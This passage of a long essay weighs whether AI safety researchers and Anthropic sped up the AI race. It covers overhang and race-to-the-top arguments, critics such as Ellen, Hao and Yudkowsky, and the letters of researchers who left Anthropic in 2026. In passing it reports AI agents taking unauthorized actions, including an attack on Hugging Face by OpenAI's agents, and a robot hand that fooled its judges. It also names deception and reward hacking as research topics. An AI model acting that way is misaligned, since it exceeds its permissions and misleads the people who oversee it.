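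If a slowdown stops large training runs but leaves researchers free to improve their methods, developers will also have a stock of better algorithms to use when it ends. Brin said that better algorithms had contributed even more to progress than scaling over the last decade or so. The argument is therefore stronger against a slowdown that restricts only the size of models than against one that also limits chips and some kinds of research.

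The third condition depends on when safety researchers do their most useful work. Christiano thought they would do most of it once they had systems much closer to being dangerous, because those systems could show interesting forms of deception or reward hacking (earning a high reward without doing what the designers wanted). If so, a year of calm progress near the end is more useful than an extra year at the beginning.

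### Safety research needs frontier models

Anthropic argued in 2023 that some dangers and safety methods can be studied only in very capable models, so researchers need access to frontier models and have to build them if nobody else will provide that access. It gave this as a major reason for its existence.

The record of the last ten years partly supports this. Several important findings did not need a frontier language model:

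- The robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object was a clear example of a system fooling its human judges, and it involved no language model at all.
- OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries showed the limits of reward models, using language models less than a tenth the size of GPT-3.

Others did need large models:

- Rae and colleagues compared models with 44 million to 280 billion parameters. The larger ones were more likely to answer a toxic prompt with toxic text, but were also better at recognizing such text. Nobody with only the small models could have known that both trends would continue.
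- Debate and amplification did not work well on the small version of GPT-3 that Christiano had hoped to use.
- The unauthorized actions by AI agents in 2026 were beyond earlier models, at least on that scale.

But a researcher who needs a capable model may not need the newest one, and almost never needs to be the first to build it. Last year's frontier model costs much less this year. Christiano conceded that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF. Researchers can also join a company that already has large models, as Irving did when he moved to DeepMind. He then helped to build Gopher, though, so his move is not a pure example of gaining access without speeding up AI.

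The best reply is that someone has to examine the newest model before the public gets it, and that companies have not usually let outsiders do this properly. Carlsmith lists things a frontier company is unusually well placed to do. It can study its own most advanced models and share the results, publish demonstrations of frightening behavior, and tell governments credibly how dangerous the technology has become. It could also put a great deal of AI labor into alignment research at the right moment.

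This is a good argument for having safety researchers inside frontier companies, but a weaker one for founding another such company, and weaker still for making its models more capable than everyone else's. METR's recent work inside Anthropic suggests that outsiders can get some of the necessary access without building frontier models themselves, although they depend on the company to grant it and to let them publish.

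If researchers learn most from models that are nearly dangerous, they need a long time with those models, so reaching that stage sooner helps only if progress then slows down. Otherwise they get the models earlier but have no more time to study them before the next ones arrive. Amodei's calls for pacing in 2026 fit this reasoning much better than the work on GPT-3 did, because nobody had arranged for progress to slow down after GPT-3.

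### The race to the top

Anthropic hopes to make AI companies compete on safety, which it calls a race to the top. It reasons that a leading company can show that it is possible to adopt safer practices and still succeed commercially, and that customers, employees and governments will then expect the same practices from its rivals. If the rivals' improvements reduce the danger by more than Anthropic's participation increases it, Anthropic has made the world safer.

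The main evidence is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies resembling the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic published in September 2023. *Two Anthropics* (2026), an essay on Anthropic's strategy, points out that this doesn't prove they copied it. All three companies faced similar pressure from governments and may have arrived at similar policies separately.

The timing fits both explanations. Anthropic published first, but the British government was preparing an international summit on AI safety for that November and asked the leading companies to set out such policies beforehand. OpenAI and DeepMind might have needed similar policies even if Anthropic had published nothing. Anthropic's example and public opinion were evidently not enough to make every competitor adopt one. Meta had enormous computing resources and still had no such policy well into 2024, without any obvious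 loss of customers or investors.

The two explanations also overlap. Critics of these policies complained that Anthropic was promoting them to officials in London and Washington. If the lobbying worked, some of the government pressure on its rivals resulted from Anthropic's influence. Officials also find it easier to ask for something that one company has already done. So Anthropic plausibly affected the form and timing of its rivals' policies. But the headings those policies share with Anthropic's are poor evidence that the rivals' models have become safer as a result.

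Labs can also imitate each other in weakening safety commitments. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally, which gave competitors a reason not to make such a pledge.

*Two Anthropics* proposes judging the strategy by whether safety practices spread between companies faster than capabilities do. It judges that the evidence up to May 2026 leaned toward capabilities spreading faster, but gives no measurements. The test is useful but not decisive, because a safety practice that spreads slowly could still prevent a disaster.

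Carlsmith is wary of hopes that depend on Anthropic doing the right thing at great cost to its business. The company has sometimes accepted such costs, as when it refused to relax its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense responded by labeling it a supply-chain risk. In March 2026 a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction and called the government's action illegal retaliation. The episode supports the claim that Anthropic will give up business for a principle, though the company's rivals may have concluded that such principles are expensive.

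### If careful people stay out

The last defense starts from the claim that somebody will build AI, and that its safety depends partly on who does. If everyone who worries about the risks refuses to take part, the builders will on average worry less about them. The world may gain some time but lose the influence of the people most likely to use that time well.

Whether this is a good trade depends on the length of the delay. Suppose each extra year of preparation lowers the chance of catastrophe by s percentage points, while the absence of careful people raises it by c points. Staying out is better only if the delay is longer than

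c / s years

If a year of preparation lowers the risk by 1 percentage point and losing careful people from the field raises it by 2, those people should stay out only if their absence delays powerful AI by more than two years. All these numbers are guesses, but the answer depends heavily on the size of the speed-up. If Christiano's work brought powerful AI closer by four days, the lost preparation raised the risk by about 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 9,000, and his presence in the field had to lower it by only that much to make up for it. A group that brought powerful AI forward by three years would have to lower the risk by 3 percentage points, which is a very large reduction when the total risk is perhaps 10 or 20%.

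If Amodei is right that researchers could learn little from weak models, a year of preparation was worth less in 2019 than it is now. But careful builders also had less opportunity to prevent a catastrophe in 2019, when no model could cause one. Both c and s were probably smaller then, and it isn't clear which has grown more since.

The argument also depends on the assumption that the replacements would have been careless. Google's history casts doubt on this assumption for OpenAI's early work. Google was the most obvious replacement, and it kept its chatbot from the public for more than two years. It did so largely to protect its reputation and advertising business, and a company with those motives might have built very dangerous systems in private. Still, the people who believed in scaling and worried about safety were, for a time, less cautious about releasing language models than Google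 was.

Carlsmith warns that anyone imagining a world without Anthropic has to consider what its staff would be doing instead. Some would be doing safety research at universities, nonprofits or other companies, or advising governments. He also worries that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent. One reader thought his essay made a complete case against taking the job at Anthropic, and suggested that he could do more good by working towards an international treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith judged the strength of the arguments differently.

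A harder objection is that if careful people each join because the others will, they may together supply much of the talent that makes the race possible. Carlsmith considers this in a footnote, where he compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma that everyone should agree to avoid. He answers that some competitors seem determined to go ahead whatever anyone else does, so a careful company that dropped out would not bring them with it.

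That answer is convincing for 2025, when several rich companies had committed themselves to building superintelligence, but less convincing for 2019. Branwen names only five people who had foreseen how far neural networks would go, and two of them, Amodei and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, worked on safety. Christiano gave John Schulman as an example of someone who would have developed RLHF anyway. Habryka thought that Schulman cared about safety too, and could probably have been dissuaded if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would help to commercialize AI. In a field that small, an agreement among a few worried people could have achieved much more than one person's refusal.

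Carlsmith also separates whether a company does good from whether a particular person should work there. An employee should expect to strengthen whatever the company is doing, so working for a harmful company is usually harmful. But he thinks some safety researchers do enough good to outweigh this. By this reasoning, a person could defend doing alignment research at Anthropic while believing the world would be better off without the company. Someone whose job is to make its models more capable would need a different defense.

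### Excusing the past and licensing the future

Two of these defenses apply mainly to past work. Christiano's claim to have done things differently is about RLHF, and a researcher with a new method would have to show separately that it improves on what others would have used. The overhang argument best fits the years before 2020, when companies had enough idle computing power to train much larger models. It gives a leading company little reason to go faster now, when AI drives much of the demand for chips, but it is still a reason to design any slowdown so that chips and methods don't accumulate during it.

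Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy can't justify GPT-3 or the scaling laws, because Anthropic adopted it afterwards. It could justify future acceleration, but only while it makes competitors safer by enough to outweigh the harm from that acceleration.

The argument that careless people would otherwise lead AI development justifies taking part in it, but not speeding it up. If the aim is to keep careful people at the frontier, they need to go only as fast as careless people would have gone without them.

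The other two defenses could justify almost any acceleration. Each new model brings new dangers to study, so researchers will always need frontier access unless they say what they must learn from the current models before anyone builds the next. And in a close race, every company, including the most reckless, can say that someone else would do the work. That claim is also more plausible in 2026 than it was in 2019, so the defense gets stronger as the technology gets more dangerous.

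Carlsmith relies on a version of this last defense but tries to limit it. He thinks Anthropic should support efforts to stop everyone from building superintelligence until people understand much better how to do it safely. Even if those efforts fail, he thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own and turn to advocacy and public alignment research. He wrote that he wished he were more confident that Anthropic would do this. His essay didn't say what conditions would make dropping out the right choice, and a reader asked him what they were.

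## What do the critics' histories say?

Some critics think that people who wanted to make AI safe did a great deal to start the race they feared. Remmelt Ellen made this case in a September 2025 essay about Anthropic's founders, whom he called "moderate accelerationists". He has also guessed that OpenAI brought a ChatGPT-like product forward by at least a few years. Much of his history comes from *Empire of AI* (2025), a book about OpenAI by the journalist Karen Hao.

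Ellen and other critics describe four ways in which safety-minded people may have sped up the race:

- They published methods and helped build products that showed other laboratories what was possible.
- They drew talent and money into AI companies by promising safety.
- They founded new companies, which then competed with the old ones.
- They made it respectable to build powerful AI.

There is good evidence that GPT-3 alerted other laboratories, and insiders have testified that rumors about Anthropic hurried OpenAI. The evidence on talent and money is patchy, and the charge about respectability depends mostly on interpretation.

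### Ellen's case against Anthropic's founders

Ellen made five accusations against Anthropic and its founders, two of them about acceleration. He wrote that the founders scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, then started a company that competed on capabilities. In his view, each of these shortened timelines so much that nothing else they did could make up for it. He also accused Anthropic of lobbying for weak rules, working with the military and campaigning mainly about risks that were cheap to address.

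One reader objected to the word "accelerationists", which usually means people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Ellen replied that he had used it to describe how the founders had acted, and accepted that they had worried about safety and tried to delay releases.

Ellen warned that the essay was "not a balanced analysis". He thought Anthropic's staff had already made the case for their work, and he wanted to make a clear one against it. He also admitted that he had made GPT look like the work of Dario Amodei and other safety researchers alone. In fact, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, officially directed the scaling, and Alec Radford led the work alongside Amodei.

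Ellen is least convincing when he judges researchers' priorities by the opening lines of their papers. He quoted the summary of the 2017 paper on human preferences, which is about usefulness and cost, but the paper's introduction also gives safety as a purpose. His point is fairer for the GPT-3 paper, which doesn't give safety as a purpose.

He also exaggerated how unusual OpenAI's methods were. He wrote that Google had refrained from training on copyrighted text, and that nobody had heard of training on a library-sized collection. But Google trained its 2019 model T5 on about 750 gigabytes of web text, nearly 20 times as much as OpenAI had used for GPT-2.

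Some of his evidence about Anthropic is modest too. His examples of competing on capabilities include a version of Claude that could take in about 75,000 words at once and a later one that could use a computer's browser. He conceded that none of his examples was a major advance. A leaked 2023 pitch to investors supports him better. In it, Anthropic planned to build a model ten times more capable than the strongest at the time, and expected to spend a billion dollars on it within 18 months.

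### Who pushed for GPT-3?

According to Hao, Amodei came to see larger language models as perhaps the fastest path to powerful AI. OpenAI had just warned that people might misuse GPT-2, and a bigger model could be more dangerous. Amodei nevertheless argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible, but not release the result immediately. Ellen thinks he wanted a lead over less careful competitors, and time to make the model safe before they caught up.

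Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips, then the most powerful for training AI models. Amodei wanted to use all of them at once, when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Many colleagues doubted that it would work, and some argued that growing in smaller steps would be more scientific and predictable. But OpenAI's leaders supported Amodei. Sutskever wanted to test his own ideas about scaling, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Sam Altman wanted to attempt something as big as possible.

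A rough calculation shows how much depended on the chips. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing. If each chip managed 30 trillion operations a second in practice, that would take about 12 days on 10,000 chips and more than six years on 50.

Other sources support Hao on Amodei's role. Brown and colleagues credited him with designing and leading the research, and Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* reports that some people in Silicon Valley regard him as the visionary who pioneered the project. Brown and colleagues also wrote that they used part of a Microsoft cluster, so Amodei may have got fewer chips than he wanted. We depend on Hao's sources inside OpenAI for the argument about smaller steps.

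If they are right, people at the same company, with access to the same chips, would have gone more slowly. That is a more realistic alternative than nobody at OpenAI scaling up language models, but it might not have delayed progress much. GPT-3 was roughly 100 times the size of GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, so a plan to scale up tenfold at a time might have required only one extra model in between.

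Hao also connects the group's work to OpenAI's funding. In 2019 Microsoft was considering a $1 billion investment, and Bill Gates was the only holdout. OpenAI's video-game player and robot hand had not impressed him, because he wanted a model that could digest books and answer questions about them. In April a few researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged GPT-2, and Hao says they swayed him just enough for the deal to go through. Ellen concludes that without GPT-2 Microsoft might not have invested, and OpenAI might not have had the computing power for GPT-3.

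Evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman partly supports the story. *Highlights musk v altman openai* describes a later gathering where Altman demonstrated GPT-4 and Gates was known to be skeptical of language models. This fits Hao's claim that the first demonstration had only just persuaded him. But the evidence doesn't show that the deal would have failed without Gates. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, already supported it. Hao suggested to Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*, that Nadella had wanted to bet on an outside laboratory as well as Microsoft's own.

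### What other laboratories did after GPT-3

Hao dates the reaction to June 2020, when OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to customers. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model, but she reports that the company's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. Researchers at Meta, then called Facebook, also asked for more resources and, when their leaders refused, put together what computing power they could find. The Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu were also interested, but treated large language models as one project among many.

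DeepMind had heard the argument for scaling earlier, from the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving. Hao reports that soon after Irving arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, he circulated a memo he had brought with him about the benefits of scaling language models. GPT-3 then led DeepMind to commit more resources. The memo further weakens DeepMind as an example of a company that would have built such models without OpenAI's influence. It also shows that safety researchers could spread the idea of scaling by changing jobs, without publishing anything.

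Hao writes that GPT-3 was "massively accelerating" the trend toward larger models, but also that no other company put unlimited money into scaling until after ChatGPT. Both can be true, because researchers became interested first and executives followed. But other companies were already building large models before ChatGPT. Google, for example, announced PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, in April 2022.

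The critics therefore have a stronger case about the spread of ideas than about the surge in investment. Amodei and his colleagues helped convince researchers elsewhere that scaling worked. But the largest investments came after ChatGPT, which OpenAI developed from their models and released almost two years after they had left.

The effect of publishing is also hard to separate from that of selling, because the GPT-3 paper came out only about two weeks before the product. Ellen says that Amodei had not wanted such a quick commercial release and felt that Altman had misled him. If customers' use of GPT-3 impressed other companies more than the paper did, Altman deserves a larger share of the blame.

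### The rumor that hurried ChatGPT

Barrington Hills Observer's *The Race to Dominate A.I* (2023), a reposted newspaper history, describes how disputes among people worried about AI led them to found rival laboratories, and how each split increased competition and pushed the companies to move faster. Ellen describes the same pattern. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI because they distrusted DeepMind under Google, and Amodei's group founded Anthropic because they distrusted OpenAI.

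Hao's reporting suggests why Anthropic's founders left when they did. A person who left with Amodei told her that, according to the scaling laws, training a frontier model would keep getting more expensive, so anyone who wanted to start a competitor had to do it soon: "we're on a clock, you know?"

A Reuters article from June 2026, carried by Inside Retail, gave evidence that Anthropic made OpenAI move faster. Four people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumors that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told his staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later.

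If OpenAI would otherwise have kept to that plan, the rumors brought its chatbot forward by about three and a half months. That roughly equals the few months Amodei thinks the world gained when Anthropic held back Claude. But the two estimates use different comparisons. The race may have started later than it would have if Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022, but earlier than it would have if Anthropic had never existed, even though Anthropic had released nothing.

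People gave other explanations closer to the time. Willison (2025) quotes a *Forbes* report from February 2023 that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot to work on more specialized products, then returned to it in November 2022, after those products had failed to catch on inside the company and tools such as the image generator Stable Diffusion had drawn attention to AI. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, recalled a whole executive meeting about whether to release ChatGPT. According to OODA Loop, he said Altman strongly favored "just trying it".

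These accounts don't contradict the Reuters story. Willison's *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* summarizes another early report that OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies, which could have included Anthropic. But the Reuters account depends on anonymous sources' memories of events more than three years earlier, during a bitter rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. An email from Altman in November 2022 would be much better evidence.

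The same article describes later influence in both directions. In late 2024, Amodei moved researchers to work on models that reason step by step, after seeing OpenAI's success with them. A year later, Anthropic released a powerful update to its programming tool, Claude Code, and OpenAI has since put more resources into its own tool, Codex. Each company seems to have led the other to do some work sooner or more intensively than it might have otherwise.

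### Money, recruits and respectability

People worried about AI risk helped to fund AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn were among Anthropic's first investors. Ellen argues that the grant kept OpenAI going after its biggest backer, Musk, left, and made the company more acceptable to safety researchers. But $30 million is 3% of what Microsoft invested in 2019, and Ellen offers no financial accounts to show that OpenAI would have run out of money without the grant. One of Anthropic's early investors replied that its founders could easily have raised as much elsewhere.

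The promise of safety probably mattered more for recruiting. Tom Brown, for example, asked how to help with AI safety and went on to build GPT-3. Ellen complains that 80,000 Hours still recommends Anthropic to talented engineers. A reader pointed out that the 80,000 Hours job board lists only Anthropic jobs that are at least loosely related to safety. Ellen conceded that he had forgotten to mention this, but answered that people hired for safety work can later move to capabilities or products. That is possible, but he gave no figures for how many have.

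Ellen argues that Amodei's group made a reckless project look responsible. If people at Meta with no interest in safety had scaled up GPT instead, he wrote, "we could at least know where we stand". He also accused the group of promoting research into how neural networks work as a solution to a problem the group was making worse. He meant that scaling produced models nobody understood, while the research encouraged people to think that understanding would catch up.

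Ellen's evidence is that he saw many more teams working on this kind of research at AI Safety Camp in 2021. This suggests that the group influenced young safety researchers. To show that the group made the race respectable to people with power, he would need to identify an investor or official who had been ready to object and changed their mind because of the safety work. He doesn't identify one.

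### The founding of OpenAI

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the decisive mistake was the launch of OpenAI in 2015, before GPT existed. TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) describes him as one of the founders of alignment research, who has warned for more than two decades that powerful AI could kill everyone. Markowitz's *Will AI save us or destroy us?* reports that on the day OpenAI launched, Yudkowsky realized that humanity probably wouldn't survive. Yudkowsky has written that the launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival" because it destroyed the beginnings of cooperation among people working on AI.

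Some of the early criticism was of OpenAI's promise to share its technology widely. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay written just after the announcement, imagines a nuclear bomb that anyone can build without scarce materials. Idealists who don't want any one country to have a monopoly send instructions to every household, and within a week the world is in ruins. OpenAI soon became much less open, but by then it was already a serious competitor to Google's DeepMind.

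It is hard to find proof that there was much cooperation to destroy. One participant in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, an online discussion, doubted the charge for a similar reason, being unsure what would have happened otherwise. In another discussion, a reader asked who had supposedly been trying to avoid a race in the early 2010s, and answered that it was certainly not Nvidia, the big technology companies or academics. A third commenter thought AI was harder to control than nuclear weapons because it needed so little capital. That argument is much weaker now for frontier models, which need enormous data centers.

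Yudkowsky judges Anthropic by the same standard. In a statement quoted in Windows Central's *Experts are warning of AI's existential risks*, he called OpenAI's management noticeably worse than the rest of the industry and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better. But he added that "None of this makes a difference" and that the law should treat all the companies alike. He and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, state their general view in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If they are right, a company can't make up for speeding up the race by being more careful, because its own superintelligence would be just as deadly.

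Critics also make this charge against Yudkowsky himself, who introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor. One writer pointed out that if OpenAI's launch was as harmful as Yudkowsky says, the harm from even a small contribution to making AI safety popular could outweigh all the good that AI safety's supporters have done.

### Replies from Anthropic and others

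Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has worked at Anthropic since 2021, answered that many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company. He wrote that he knew a lot that wasn't public, still strongly disagreed with Ellen, and would have quit years ago if he hadn't. He said he didn't have the time or energy for a detailed response, so readers can't check most of his objections.

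His profile mentions earlier work at the 3A Institute but not at OpenAI, so he probably did not witness the decisions about GPT-2 and GPT-3. He also questioned Hao's reliability on Anthropic, but Ellen uses Hao's book mainly as a source on OpenAI. More importantly, Ellen assumed that Anthropic's founders had produced no safety research groundbreaking enough to justify the lost time, while Hatfield-Dodds thought that Anthropic had published important safety work.

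Hao (2025) has corrected one serious mistake in her book. She had compared how much water Google's planned data center in Cerrillos, Chile, could use with how much the community's residents used. A government document gave the wrong units, so her figure for the residents was too low by a factor of 1,000. With the right units, the data center could use about 1.05 times as much water as the roughly 88,000 residents. Hao took full responsibility and acknowledged that a basic check would have prevented the error. The mistake is a reason to check her figures, but it is weak evidence about whether she correctly reported who wanted to scale up GPT-3.

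Ellen's essay also quotes a report that Anthropic, which groups its safeguards into levels, had not publicly defined the fourth level when it began applying the third. Hubinger has called this false, because Anthropic's policy specified which abilities would require level four and the company had tested Claude Opus 4 for them. The dispute is relevant to how far we should trust Anthropic's promises, but not to whether its founders sped up AI.

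A broader reply is that chips, transformers and commercial demand would have produced the race anyway. Hao's own reporting partly supports this. Google had invented the transformer, and researchers at several companies wanted to build giant models after seeing GPT-3. But Hao does not think they would have got the money. A Chinese AI researcher told her that no team in China could have raised $1 billion without explaining exactly what the technology would look like and what it would be good for. Hao concluded that other American companies would not have taken the risk either, and that the race depended on OpenAI's rich founders, its unusual beliefs and Altman's talent for raising money.

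If Hao is right, Altman was at least as necessary to the race as Amodei, so her history is a stronger case against OpenAI as a whole than against the safety researchers who worked there. Ellen could answer that both were necessary, and that either could have prevented the race by refusing.

### What the critics think the harm was

Even if the race would have come anyway, some critics would still object to the kind of industry it created. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that everyone may die, so they care most about when superintelligence arrives and whether governments can stop it. Ellen shares much of this fear and doubts that anyone can ever control such systems well enough. But he also defines safety as protecting people alive now, and criticizes Anthropic over military work, pollution and artists' lost income.

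Hao is mainly concerned about power. In *The Saga at OpenAI*, she told Hendrix that almost no one in the world had a say in decisions that a tiny group made behind closed doors. *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025) describes Hao's book as an argument that the company is becoming a global force to rival the colonial powers. Hao is also wary of the fears that motivate Yudkowsky. She welcomed the parts of President Biden's 2023 order on AI about testing and discrimination, but was troubled that officials had added rules based on existential risk. She saw this as a sign that they relied too heavily on advice from AI companies.

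Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who helped lead Google's research on AI ethics, objected to the growth of language models for other reasons. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), she and her co-authors asked "How big is too big?" and discussed how to limit the risks. She says Google forced her out in a dispute over the paper, while the company said she had resigned. She has also complained that AI developers neglect ordinary engineering practice. She was shocked that they did not follow the example of electronic component makers, who state what a part is for, test it under good and bad conditions and document the results.

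Ellen holds up Gebru's paper as an example of how careful researchers write, and wishes that Amodei's group had opposed scaling as she did. He admits that they would probably have had to leave OpenAI sooner. Gebru's experience suggests that protest alone might have achieved little, since Google announced PaLM about a year after her paper came out.

The critics' complaints can require opposite remedies. A slower race between the same few companies would give Yudkowsky some of the time he wants, but it would leave power concentrated, which is Hao's complaint. If companies and governments negotiated the slowdown in private, it could concentrate power further. The critics also disagree about openness. Ellen blames Amodei's group for publishing the scaling laws and telling competitors how to build better models, while Hao criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for their secrecy.

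## What do researchers say after leaving?

Ellen and Hao write about the companies from outside. In 2026, several researchers left Anthropic and publicly explained why. They said a lot about the industry, but much less about whether their own work had sped up AI.

### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024. He first did capabilities work, using reinforcement learning to make Claude better at operating a computer. He later led a team responsible for research infrastructure, the systems researchers use to run experiments, which can help both capabilities and safety researchers. He left around the end of August 2026 and wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that he did so partly because he "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed".

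He is firmer about acceleration. He believes Anthropic has "significantly accelerated the AI race" by advancing the frontier itself, by pushing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself, and by helping Chinese companies through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. He doesn't estimate how much sooner advances came as a result. Amodei has already conceded in general terms that being ahead speeds up the field. Distillation is a little different, because it helps a company catch up with the frontier but does not by itself move the frontier forward.

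Zarkesh wrote that it was "deeply unsettling" to consider that work he had been so proud of might have made the world worse. He doesn't say which work he meant or whether someone else would have done it. Better research infrastructure may have contributed to the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, but nobody has published an estimate of his team's contribution.

He was even more concerned about Anthropic's "dogmatic and hawkish" attitude to competitors and to China, which he thought had made national and international agreements harder to reach. If he is right, the harm could be much greater than that of a few weeks of acceleration, for the reason Christiano and Habryka gave when they worried about the number of competitors.

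Zarkesh also believes that Anthropic's founders were sincere, that the company recruits altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. He praises its alignment research, its work with politicians and its efforts to make people aware of the risks. He counts the embedded evaluators, the delayed training run and the transfer of many capabilities researchers to safety as real sacrifices. He doesn't ask Anthropic to close, and thinks it is now in an extraordinary position to do good. Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to a Business Insider report cited by Faisal (2026) in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*.

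### How good intentions could speed up a race

Zarkesh thinks that Anthropic's wish to make AI safe has itself pushed the company to go faster. 新浪科技's *研究者离职后公开信爆火* (2026) reports that he calls this the paradox of "competitive altruism". The argument has five steps:

1. People at Anthropic believe they are more likely than their competitors to do good with powerful AI.
2. If they are right, keeping Anthropic ahead helps the world, so staying ahead becomes a duty as well as a commercial goal.
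3. Any decision that might cost Anthropic its lead then needs an extremely strong justification, and it gets easier to excuse compromises on safety.
4. The case for staying ahead depends on competitors being less trustworthy. The better Anthropic's staff think of OpenAI, the harder it is to defend their own speed, so they have an incentive to go on thinking badly of it.
5. Companies that distrust each other find it hard to agree on a slowdown.

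Without an agreement, staying ahead seems even more necessary, and the cycle can continue.

Zarkesh thinks the incentive also affects individuals, because people who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to think that their work may be harmful. He wrote that he did not fully appreciate his own motivated reasoning (reaching a conclusion partly because one wants it to be true) until he left. According to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), he already called the company's culture a "hive mind" while he worked there, but did not realize that its distrust might be turning important partners into enemies.

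His main evidence is how Anthropic's strategy changed. He writes that the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress toward self-improving AI as desirable. His account fits what Moskovitz and Branwen remembered of Amodei's early plans. But Zarkesh did not see most of the change happen, since he arrived seven months after Anthropic advertised Claude 3 as setting new industry benchmarks.

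He did work at Anthropic when it dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally, which he cites as a case of safety policy giving way to competition. He also cites Anthropic's reversal of its decision to end "zero data retention", an arrangement under which it does not store what certain customers send to its models.

Ordinary commercial pressure could explain these changes without any paradox. A company with no moral ambitions would also not want to fall behind or lose customers, and OpenAI has raced just as hard. Zarkesh's argument is more useful for explaining why people who are frightened of AI keep building it, and why they may feel better about doing so than they should.

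Someone with an incentive to distrust a person may still be right to distrust them. Amodei has said he left OpenAI because of dishonesty, and IT之家 quotes Zarkesh as accepting that Anthropic has historical reasons for its suspicion. But 新浪科技 reports that Zarkesh once attributed some of Sam Altman's decisions to bad motives, then concluded after hearing the other side that he had been too pessimistic.

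A recent exchange between the two companies partly supports him. On November 22, OpenAI published its base models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, and proposed it as one basis for common limits on capabilities. AI companies normally keep these figures private. Zarkesh called the disclosure "a true olive branch", although he noted that OpenAI might expect such limits to favor it. Eight days later, Amodei's second essay on pacing mentioned the disclosure in one sentence, which Zarkesh considered dismissive.

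However, 新浪科技 adds that Zarkesh made a similar complaint about OpenAI, whose leaders published an essay on the same day as Amodei's without responding to Anthropic's proposals. Both companies behaved in much the same way, so Anthropic's moral beliefs can't be the whole explanation. And on December 4, Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. He also argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Zarkesh had expected reasonable objections to any such measure and warned that even Anthropic might struggle to separate those objections from its competitive interests.

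### Coxon and Benton

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, in a thread of seven posts on X. He had spent three years on pretraining research, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not really understood how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic did understand, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to reach superintelligence first.

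That is close to the first half of Zarkesh's argument, and Coxon published it more than two months earlier. Coxon also said in *Scoop*, an Axios interview (Mills, 2026), that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. Their accounts support each other, though Zarkesh had probably read Coxon's thread before writing his letter.

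Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, so he knew OpenAI much better. He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners in future. So when he calls the company irresponsible, he is mainly criticizing it for taking part in the race at all.

In the thread, Coxon does not say whether his own research sped AI up, though he spent three years on pretraining research at two leading companies, which is about as close to the frontier as a researcher can get. He does challenge one of the usual defenses by asking researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Presumably he no longer found that a good enough reason to stay, but he doesn't say whether he had found it good enough during those three years.

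Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that AI companies were on track to impose "an unprecedented level of risk on society". He blamed competition, which he said leads every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He also thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as bad as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He thought even holding AI progress at its current pace could be a win.

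Benton was moving to METR. He argued that governments would lack the political will to restrain AI while the public could not see what was happening at the frontier. He said companies should therefore disclose how fast their models are improving, report near-misses and submit to independent assessments.

He didn't say whether his own research had made Claude safer or helped Anthropic go faster. He came closest when he described safety researchers he knows at AI companies. They feel trapped, he wrote, because if their companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. His move to METR suggests that he thought he could do more good there, but he could believe that and still think his previous job was worthwhile.

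### Former employees who stand by their work

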